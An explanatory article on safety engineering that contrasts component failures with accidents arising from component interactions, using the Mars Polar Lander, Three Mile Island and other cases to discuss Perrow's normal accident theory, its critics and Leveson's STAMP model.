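# System-theoretic accident analysis and accidents from component interactions

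## Accidents in which every part worked as specified

System-theoretic accident analysis is an approach in safety engineering that explains accidents by how the parts of a system interact. Most older methods start by looking for the part that broke, which is the right place to start for a burst pipe or a snapped cable. But in some accidents, each valve, program and operator did what the instructions required, and the combination still wrecked the plant or the spacecraft. Two bodies of theory focus on these interactions. Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory traces certain accidents to failures, often small ones, that combine in ways nobody anticipated. Engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem, and she and her colleagues used it to develop STPA, a method for finding hazards before an accident happens.

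### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it on 3 December that year. The spacecraft turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the Martian atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had omitted a radio link during the descent, so the investigators had no flight data. In *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded that the software had probably shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The board had little doubt about this cause, though it could not rule out six other plausible ones.

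Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The computer read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two "contact" readings in a row as a landing. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, the legs sprang open, and the jolt made the sensors give a short false signal. In tests, the mean length of these signals ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two contact readings in a row, one under 10 never does, and one in between may do so, depending on its timing.

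The software stored the pulse as a landing signal. At 40 metres, when it could first act on that signal, it checked for broken sensors and would ignore any that showed contact, since the lander was still in the air. The pulse had occurred about a minute earlier, so the sensor correctly read "no contact" and passed the check. But no code had cleared the stored signal. Engine shutdown required only a stored signal, a healthy sensor and the right altitude, and all three conditions were met. The lander, descending at 13 metres per second, would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

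After the loss, engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister craft, built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The first run gave pulses of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds on the three legs, and the second gave 16, 12 and 25. The pulses from one leg in the first run and two in the second would have stopped the engines. The flaw, which took one line of code to fix, had been found by chance during a test of the 2001 lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down later.

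None of the decisions behind the flaw looks foolish. The system requirements called for reading the sensors from well before entry, because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on earlier missions. They also prohibited using the readings until the lander had descended to 12 metres, which the project later changed to 40. This prohibition got lost when engineers copied the requirements into the software team's specification. The software team also did not know about the pulses, which a test had revealed on 16 June 1997. Two weeks after the test, the team reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors present.

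In *STPA Introduction*, a set of MIT teaching slides, John Thomas (2024) concludes from the case that every component did exactly what its designers had specified and that none failed. Whether that is true depends on what "failed" means.

### Failure, loss and hazard

A component is whatever an analyst treats as a single part of the system, such as a sensor, a program, an operator or even a whole department. Its specification is a statement of what it must do and under what conditions. A component fails when it does not meet its specification. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

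A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or, in the lander's case, a wasted mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A kitchen full of gas is a hazard even though it may do no harm for hours, because a safety engineer assumes that somebody will strike a match. The lander's hazard was having its engines off while it was still high above the ground, and gravity was the only outside condition needed to cause the loss.

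Reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of losses. A relief valve that opens at its rated pressure every time is reliable, but it is dangerous if it vents toxic gas over a public footpath. Bench testing will not reveal this danger, because it comes from the valve's location. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, calls statements about the safety of a valve meaningless without its context. Conversely, an operator who ignores a procedure because following it would be dangerous in the circumstances is unreliable by the definition above, but makes the plant safer.

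Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

### Chains of events

Much of traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture corrodes the steel of a pressure tank, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments hit somebody nearby. Breaking any link prevents the injury, so engineers coat the steel or make it thicker, lower the pressure as the tank ages, and put up screens to catch the fragments. Leveson grants that this works well where the only things that go wrong are physical failures. But as Thomas describes the model, its events are faults and failures, meaning departures from intended or specified behaviour, so the chain leaves out behaviour that meets the specification.

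Two standard methods are based on this picture. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the US Air Force, to find the combinations of faults that could accidentally launch a Minuteman missile. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces an early example about a hot water tank. The tank ruptures if the relief valve fails to lift AND the heating fails to switch off. The heating fails to switch off if the temperature device fails, OR the controller fails, OR the gas valve fails to close. An analyst uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the unwanted event. This tree has three, each pairing the relief valve failure with one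 of the heating faults. The relief valve deserves the most attention because it is in all three.

A fault tree also lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose that a machine has two sensors, that either one is enough to prevent an accident, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, the second figure is still 1 in 1,000, and the answer is

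1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that one in ten of each sensor's failures comes from something that disables both at once, such as a power cut. That shared cause disables both sensors once in 10,000 demands. Coincidental failures add less than one in a million, so the total is still about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times worse than the first answer, although each sensor is as reliable as before. If every failure has a shared cause, the total is 1 in 1,000 and the second sensor adds no protection.

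Shared causes are easy to miss because they often lie outside the machinery. When the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India released toxic gas in 1984, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of action. Leveson attributes this to engineering and management decisions with common causes, but an analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities of these failures would have called it a once-in-a-lifetime coincidence. An analyst can include dependence in a fault tree, as the power cut shows, but must first know about it and then quantify it.

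Any one of the lander's three sensors could stop the engines, so missing a touchdown would take three failures, but a false shutdown would take only one false signal. In the two later tests, three of the six pulses would have triggered a shutdown. If each leg had an even chance of producing such a pulse, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false landing signal would be 1 − (1/2)³, or 7 in 8. This figure is rough, because six pulses are a tiny sample and all three legs deploy on the same craft, but JPL's board also thought it almost certain that at least one leg had given a false signal. No sensor failure rate, however accurate, would have revealed this problem, because healthy sensors normally produced these pulses.

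The same oversight once led to an explosion in a US Air Force system. Leveson describes a system with two relief valves, in which the operator was to open the second if the first did not work. A thorough probabilistic analysis had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve and the "open" light came on, but the valve had stayed shut. The light worked as specified, but it was wired to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had opened. The operator therefore saw no reason to use the backup, and the low probability of both valves failing did not prevent the accident.

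The other standard method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), works in the opposite direction, from the ways each component or step can fail to the consequences. An entry for one of the lander's sensors might list the failure (stuck on "contact"), the effect (engines stop at 40 metres) and the remedy (software to detect and ignore the sensor). The engineers tested for this fault, and the software marked the stuck sensor as bad, ignored it and shut the engines down at the true touchdown. The test gave the team some confidence in the design, but the design had no defence against a misleading signal from a working sensor.

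Traditional methods were of some use on the lander. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the descent that included a premature touchdown signal. The team had no concerns after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the design and testing of the software, but its understanding of the code was mistaken. After the loss, JPL's board recommended using fault trees more and earlier. It also credited the technique with exposing a second software error, which could have kept the lander from switching to its backup radio receiver. Leveson's judgement that fault trees are inadequate therefore applies only if they focus on component failure. A fault tree can include an event such as "engines stop too early", but, as Thomas argues, it lacks a systematic way of finding the causes. Analysts supply these from their own understanding of the system, and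 they often reduce software to a single box labelled "software failure" with nothing below it.

### Component interaction accidents

Leveson calls an accident like the lander's a "component interaction accident", meaning one caused by unsafe interactions among components, even if none of them failed. In her earlier paper, she used Perrow's term "system accident" for it, which can be confusing because Perrow's notion requires several failures.

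Leveson's chemical reactor example is in some ways clearer than the lander. A computer at a plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the program should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a signal came in that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air. The low oil could be counted as a small fault, though Leveson does not count it as one. Either way, the reactor overheated because the rule, though it sounded sensible, froze the controls when the reactor needed more cooling.

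One could object that the design failed in both cases. The reactor needed a better rule, and somebody at Lockheed Martin should not have dropped a sentence from the lander's requirements. On this view, writing requirements badly is a failure to do a job properly, and "nothing failed" sounds like an excuse.

Whether the Mars Polar Lander's software worked as specified depends on which specification is used. The code met the software team's own specification, because it generated a landing event after two consecutive contact readings from a sensor that had passed its check. But it violated the system requirements one level up, because it used readings from before the lander had descended to 40 metres. JPL's board judged the software by the system requirements and wrote that it was "not properly implemented". Thomas's claim that no component failed is true only if the code is judged by the software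 team's specification.

Leveson's wording also leaves open whether the software failed. Leveson defines failure as not performing an intended function, then ties intended function to specified requirements, but a little later allows for requirements that are merely assumed. Everybody on the project assumed that the engines would keep running until the lander was down. If that assumption counts as a requirement on the software, the software failed. The lander as a whole failed by any standard, because its function was to land.

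"Nothing failed" therefore always means "nothing failed relative to these specifications", and anyone can turn a component interaction accident into a component failure by rewriting a specification afterwards. The term is thus a poor way of sorting accidents into natural kinds, but Leveson's argument does not depend on that. She openly attributes such accidents to errors in the system design. Her claim is about remedies, and the distinction is useful for choosing them. If every component met its written specification perfectly and never wore out, the corroded tank would not burst, but the lander would still crash, and the reactor would still overheat if the same signal arrived at the same moment. A second copy of the lander's program would not have helped either, since both copies would have stopped the engines together.

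Testing each part against its specification does not help either. The lander's unit tests checked the requirements that the software team had on paper, so the missing requirement went untested. To find it, somebody had to compare the specifications with one another and with the hardware's actual behavior, and ask whether the engines could stop in mid-air with everything in working order. It is fair to call the omission a design failure, but doing so does not help an engineer look for similar omissions.

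The replacement test requires a written specification. When requirements are vague or unwritten, the distinction between a failed part and a bad combination of parts becomes unclear.

### Pipelines of AI models

In a pipeline of AI models, each model does part of a task and passes its output on. In a hypothetical clinic, one model condenses a patient's records into half a page, a second drafts a treatment plan from the summary, and a third checks the plan against the summary. To stay within half a page, the first model leaves out a drug allergy from decades ago. The second proposes the drug, and the third finds no discrepancy because the plan is consistent with the summary. Each model has arguably followed its instructions, but the patient is in danger. The specification of such a model may be only a few sentences of plain English, so people can disagree about whether "summarise the records"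 includes keeping the allergies. Leveson's approach was made for systems in which a controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it, while the models in this clinic mostly pass text from one to the next. How well does a hazard analysis built on control loops work for such pipelines?

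## Perrow's normal accidents: complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow studied organisations. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had given no thought to industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He set out his theory in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and expanded it in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow calls an accident a "normal accident", or "system accident", if the structure of the system makes it unavoidable in the long run, however rare it is.

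### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two separate loops of water. The primary loop carried heat away from the reactor core in water kept under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. In the steam generators, this heat turned water in the secondary loop to steam, which drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled the pressure in the primary loop.

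Early on 28 March 1979, a crew at Three Mile Island was clearing a blocked pipe in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. Water had leaked into the air lines that work this equipment's valves, as it had at least twice before. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, probably because of the leak. This timing comes from the President's Commission on the accident, whose account is in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*.

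At first the plant responded as its designers had intended. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The primary water heated and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to relieve the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6% as much heat as before, and the plant had to remove that heat.

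Three emergency pumps started to feed the steam generators, and at 14 seconds an operator noticed they were running. No water got through, because a valve was closed on each of the two supply lines. Two lights on the panel showed this, but a maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds but stuck open. A light showed that the electric power used to open it was off, so the operators assumed it had shut.

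The reactor was now losing coolant, but no instrument showed the water level in the core, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped so far that two large emergency pumps switched on and poured about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute into the reactor. The pressurizer level rose further. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill up, because a full one makes the pressure hard to control and can lead to damage. About two and a half minutes later, one of them shut off one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

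Within about another minute, the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the core and up into the pressurizer, so its gauge rose as the core emptied. The operators responded by draining more coolant. About 100 alarms had gone off by then, and one operator later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

Other signs of the leak had innocent explanations. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F (141°C), but it had been running hot for weeks because of a small leak, and the operators attributed the reading to leftover heat. Someone discovered the closed feedwater valves after eight minutes, which made little difference to the outcome but gave the operators another puzzle.

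At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve below the stuck one. They did not restore the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour, and by then as much as two-thirds of the core had been above the water. Over half of the core melted. The plant released a little radiation, which according to the NRC had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Perrow counts four failures: the feedwater pumps stopped, the emergency supply valves were closed, the relief valve stuck, and its indicator light was misleading. All four had taken effect within about 13 seconds. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, listed six failures, but the count matters less to Perrow's theory than how the failures combined. The operators had explanations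 for most of the individual readings, but no familiar fault explained a full pressurizer at low pressure.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow traces accidents like this one to complex interactions and tight coupling in a system. He did not yet distinguish these two properties in the 1981 article, but he did in the book.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. Its opposite is linearity, where the parts affect one another in an expected order or at least in plain view. Size alone does not make a system complex. An assembly line may have thousands of parts, but a fault in the middle does not interact in some strange way with a fault near the end. Perrow gives these marks of the two kinds of system:

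| | Complex | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Unrelated parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Connections | One part serves several others | Each connection has one purpose |
| Subsystems | Interconnected | Separate |
| Feedback loops | Many | Few |
| Controls | Several, affecting one another | Single-purpose and separate |
| Information | Indirect | Direct |
| Substitutes for parts, materials or people | Few | Many |
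| Understanding of the process | Limited | Extensive |

Three Mile Island had most of the characteristics on the left. The steam generators belonged to both water loops, so a fault in one loop upset the other, and the operators had to infer the level in the core from a gauge on a different vessel. Designers often accept such connections for efficiency. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another burns less fuel, but the two processes can go wrong together. Even in the most vulnerable systems, most interactions are linear. Perrow's rough figures, as reported in Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of the book, are 90% in a complex system and 99% in a linear one, so the share of complex interactions is ten times as high in the complex system.

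Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so a change in one quickly affects others. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. There is also little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. Designers have to build in any buffers, backups and substitutes beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. For example, the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox reactors, such as the one at Three Mile Island, could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their feedwater, while Perrow gives 15 minutes for one competing design and 30 for another. During the Three Mile Island accident, they took about a minute and 45 seconds.

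Since a system can have either property without the other, Perrow drew a chart with four corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | The post office | Universities |

When a dam fails, people understand what is happening but can't stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but they seldom do much harm because a department can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. System accidents are mainly a risk in the top right corner of Perrow's chart, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, because operators there have the least time to understand unexpected events.

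### Who should decide

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage, because they need decisions to be both decentralised and centralised, and an organisation can hardly do both at once. Perrow argues that complexity calls for decentralised decisions because only the people working with the equipment have a chance of making sense of several small failures that interact. Tight coupling, he argues, calls for centralised decisions because the process moves fast in a fixed order and only those at the top can see all of it. He found that risky systems usually leaned towards central control, which suits managers, but he also granted that a quick central response to a failure had its advantages. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign.

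The problem is partly solved when one action is always safe. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that the sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one, and that a carrier usually has little other traffic around it, so a plane that climbs away is unlikely to meet another. Calling off a landing is less safe at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They had no way of knowing about those aircraft. Three Mile Island was more like the airport. Cutting back the emergency water protected the pressurizer but endangered the core, while leaving it on seemed to the operators to protect the core but endanger the pressurizer.

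### System accidents and component interaction accidents

Perrow distinguishes incidents from accidents by how far the damage spreads. He divides a system into parts (such as a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the secondary cooling loop) and the whole plant. An incident damages only parts or units, while an accident damages a subsystem or the whole plant. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to others in a sequence that somebody had anticipated. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody had anticipated.

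Perrow's system accident therefore begins with failures that interact, while Leveson's component interaction accident may involve no failures. Leveson and colleagues also make this criticism, observing that Perrow defines even an "accident" as a kind of failure. Perrow also requires that the interaction was unanticipated. Leveson does not, so her definition would still include an accident caused by an interaction that one team knew about and never mentioned to another.

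The distinction is less sharp in practice, because Perrow uses "failure" to cover faults in design and procedures as well as in equipment, operators, supplies and the environment. In this sense the Mars Polar Lander had failures too, such as the lost requirement. If a failure is instead a component not meeting its specification, the lander arguably had none, and Three Mile Island had only three of the four failures Perrow counts. The relief valve's light worked as designed, showing only whether the valve had received a command. The operators who cut back the water were also following their training. Three Mile Island thus fits both categories, since broken parts and working parts together misled the operators.

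Perrow was also less strict in 1981 than his later definition suggests. He wrote that a normal accident could have a single source if it led to further events nobody had anticipated, though this still requires something to go wrong at the start.

### The argument that accidents are inevitable

Perrow's claim is that some systems will have such accidents however well people run them. His argument has four premises:

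1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so small failures keep occurring.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in more ways than anyone can foresee, and some combinations defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before the operators can work out what is happening.
4. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because it makes the system more complex.

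Perrow concludes that a complex and tightly coupled system will eventually have a system accident. He argues that if such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

The number of possible combinations of components makes the second premise plausible. An operator testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position for no good reason. A thousand valves make 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and over 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but no team of engineers could examine them all.

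"Sooner or later" also has a simple mathematical form. If a plant has a probability *p* of a system accident in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years of operation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one accident is about 33% after 400 plant-years and over 99% after 5,000. It approaches certainty for any *p* above zero, so an accident can be inevitable and still be very rare. An accident expected once in a million years is a weak reason to close a plant. The case for abandoning a technology therefore requires an estimate of the accident rate, which the four premises do not provide.

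### Were the failures avoidable?

One possible objection to the first premise is that Three Mile Island was neglected, and better maintenance would have prevented much of what went wrong. The leak into the air lines was an old problem. Relief valves of this type had failed at least 11 times at other plants. Two weeks before the accident, the owner had violated federal rules by taking three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service.

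Perrow answers that this state of affairs is ordinary. Ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months, and he thought the nuclear industry was more careful than most. Engineers can fix any particular fault, but they cannot make every component nearly perfect at a price anyone would pay. That seems right, but the number of small failures can still vary. Fewer failures have fewer chances to combine, so maintenance can lower the rate of system accidents, even if not to zero.

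The second premise faces a harder objection, which concerns the accident on which Perrow built the theory. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, and that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain it. Perrow's own article contains good evidence for this view. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, the operators saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the valve in time. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated, and he and his colleagues urged the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. Their memo stalled in the customer service department for months, and the company sent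 it out only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had described much the same sequence in a report that the NRC received in November 1977.

Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. The NRC received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts also thought that the memo's advice was dangerous, because leaving the pumps on could fill the pressurizer. The new instructions did prove dangerous when operators at another plant followed them several months after the accident, and they were changed back to something closer to the old ones.

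Hopkins's account of this accident is more convincing. The flood of reports explains why a warning might go unnoticed, but engineers had noticed this one and pursued it for months. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found human and institutional failures alongside the mechanical ones, and judged the operators' training deficient. Someone had therefore anticipated the combination that caused most of the damage. This deprives the theory of its best example, but the trouble with the revised instructions still suggests that its premise is right and that people cannot foresee all such combinations.

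### A small category with vague borders

Hopkins criticizes normal accident theory more broadly in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, its concepts are ill defined, parts of it appear to be wrong, and it is of little use for policy.

Perrow concedes that system accidents are a small category. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year at the time of his book. He estimated that 10% of the events were accidents rather than incidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10% of those accidents were system accidents, which comes to between 15 and 30 a year. He also denies that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were system accidents. In his view, people made large, avoidable mistakes in all four.

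John Downer, a sociologist of technology, defends the theory on this point in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). He argues that a narrow category can still be real, and few critics deny that accidents of this kind are possible. He also thinks it is useful for policy to know that some accidents are unavoidable, since the only sure protection is not to build certain systems. Downer adds a second unavoidable kind, the "epistemic accident", in which engineers rely on a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. In 1988, for example, 18 feet of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The designers had divided the skin into small panels to contain any tear, and engineers had good reason to think that inspectors would catch cracks before they grew dangerous. But many tiny cracks along a row of rivets had suddenly joined up. By Perrow's definitions this was a component failure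 accident, which he considers preventable. If Downer is right, Perrow's distinction between system and component failure accidents does not separate unavoidable accidents from avoidable ones.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Perrow admits in a footnote that he may have placed industries on the chart partly by how often they had system accidents, when he should have looked only at their design. If so, accident-prone industries would naturally end up in the dangerous corner. Leveson and colleagues add that he gives each industry a single position, although designs within an industry differ. For example, the US nuclear industry has mostly used one basic design, while other countries have used others.

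Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's chart with accident records, less convincingly. Nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner, yet none has detonated by accident, while mining and manufacturing are lower down and have many accidents. But Perrow's prediction is about system accidents, and he attributes most accidents in mines and factories to component failures. They also cite chemical plants as an example of dangerous manufacturing, although Perrow lists them separately, in the same corner as nuclear plants.

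The theory's vagueness makes it hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the problem that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future accident. This problem applies to the bare claim that an accident will happen some day, as the formula above shows, but not to all of Perrow's claims. In 1981 he counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in US nuclear plants and predicted about 16 more over the next five years, or roughly 400 plant-years. Given an agreed definition of a near accident, a count could have shown that predicted rate of one per 25 plant-years to be wrong. Researchers could also test whether complex and tightly coupled systems have more system accidents than others, but they would first have to rate each design on both properties without looking at its accident record.

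### Carriers and air traffic control

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues thought they had found counterexamples to Perrow's conclusion. They studied two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid and firefighting teams. All did dangerous work but, in the researchers' view, rarely had serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety record to how people worked in them. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the usual recommendations, including redundancy, authority for the people closest to the danger, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from near misses. If such practices can keep complex and tightly coupled systems safe, then fast-spreading failures need not end in an accident, and Perrow's conclusion is false.

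Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and strictly limits how one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. The distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues also argue that the systems are not very complex, citing a statement by La Porte and a co-author that the people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". On this reading, the safety of these systems supports Perrow's theory. Dulac and colleagues contrast them with the Space Shuttle, which flew with over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its 4,000 or so most critical components.

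Air traffic control can be called loosely coupled without repeating Perrow's mistake of calling a system loosely coupled because it is safe. Its sectors and spacing are features of the design that anyone can check without knowing the accident rate. Perrow agrees that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling there. It is less clear that aircraft carriers are loosely coupled. Much of their slack disappears in wartime, when planes have to fly on schedule, and Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in war and peace. They also say that the accident rate for carrier landings is relatively high, which makes carriers an odd model of safety.

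So the high-reliability studies do not refute Perrow, or show how much good training and a safety culture would help in a system that really is complex and tightly coupled. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a better test case, the near misses in the US handling of nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did. But Leveson and colleagues remark that the same history could be evidence of either the military's luck or the robustness of its defences.

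### Safety devices that do harm

The Fermi reactor near Detroit shows how a safety device can cause an accident. A safety committee had insisted that the builders add pieces of zirconium sheet metal inside the reactor as an extra precaution, and these did not appear on the blueprints. In 1966 the liquid sodium coolant tore one piece loose and carried it to a place where it blocked the flow. Part of the core overheated and melted, damaging four fuel assemblies, two of which welded together.

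The case supports Perrow's fourth premise only in part. Perrow classes it as a component failure accident, because one loose piece of metal was enough to cause it. The sheet was also not a backup for anything, so it illustrates the danger of added safety devices in general rather than of redundancy in the strict sense. The *Challenger* disaster is a better example of the danger of redundancy. Managers launched the shuttle in cold weather partly because each joint in its boosters had a second rubber seal. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, so the backup did not protect the crew.

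Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking. They object that Perrow considers no other engineering remedy, though many of the best ones make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, fit connectors that go together in only one way, or add interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. Some measures, such as lifeboats on a ship, help even when nobody foresaw what would cause the accident.

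This is a strong objection to the premise but a little unfair to Perrow, who did recommend redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that his two properties help designers identify this remedy. The remaining disagreement is largely about what such redesigns would sacrifice. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, and he doubts owners will accept the loss. Dulac and colleagues reply that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and that how much risk to accept for the rest is a political and moral question as well as a technical one.

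Babcock & Wilcox made one such trade after Three Mile Island. Its reactors had been able to keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime but relied on the relief valve to control the pressure. The company changed this so that the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, and less depended on the valve. Accidents that are inevitable under one design may be avoidable under another, so Perrow's argument applies much better to particular designs than to whole industries. Redesign has limits in a fission plant, though, because the core keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and the operators have to remove it whether or not they understand what has gone wrong.

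## Leveson's STAMP: accidents as inadequate control

Perrow doubted that engineers could make certain systems safe without rebuilding them, while Leveson treats the same interactions as something to be controlled. An analyst using her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), identifies the condition the system had to maintain to stay safe and works out why it wasn't maintained. The reason may be a broken part, but it may also be a missing instruction, a misleading gauge, or two departments that each left a job to the other.

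### Safety as an emergent property

A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and switched off the engines, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars would not start on arrival. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* includes this case among its examples of accidents without a component failure. The device worked as designed, and no bench test would have exposed the problem, because it arose from the car being on a moving ferry.

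Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and arises from how the system's parts interact. This is why a reliable relief valve can still be dangerous in the wrong place.

On a modest reading, this claim means that nobody can establish safety by examining a system's parts one at a time. The ferry case supports this reading, and it follows that joining two safe systems creates a new system that needs its own analysis. On a stronger reading, nobody could work out whether a system is safe even with full knowledge of its parts, their connections and their surroundings. Leveson does call emergent properties "irreducible", but her engineering does not depend on the stronger reading, and hazard analysis would be hopeless if it were true.

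### Constraints, levels and process models

STAMP has three building blocks. The most basic is the safety constraint, a condition the system must maintain to avoid a hazard. In the English chemical reactor, the temperature had to stay below a certain level. The designers chose to cool the reactor with a condenser, which added a second constraint, that water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. They then gave control of the valves to a computer, which added a third, that the program must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Each design decision turns a general constraint into more specific ones, and part of the constraint can be lost in the process, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander's requirements.

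A constraint can be enforced without a computer or an operator. A mechanical interlock could have prevented the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve was shut. Leveson calls this a passive control, because it works just by being there. An active control has to detect a condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. Active controls are often lighter and more flexible, and they work over long distances, but they can fail in more ways.

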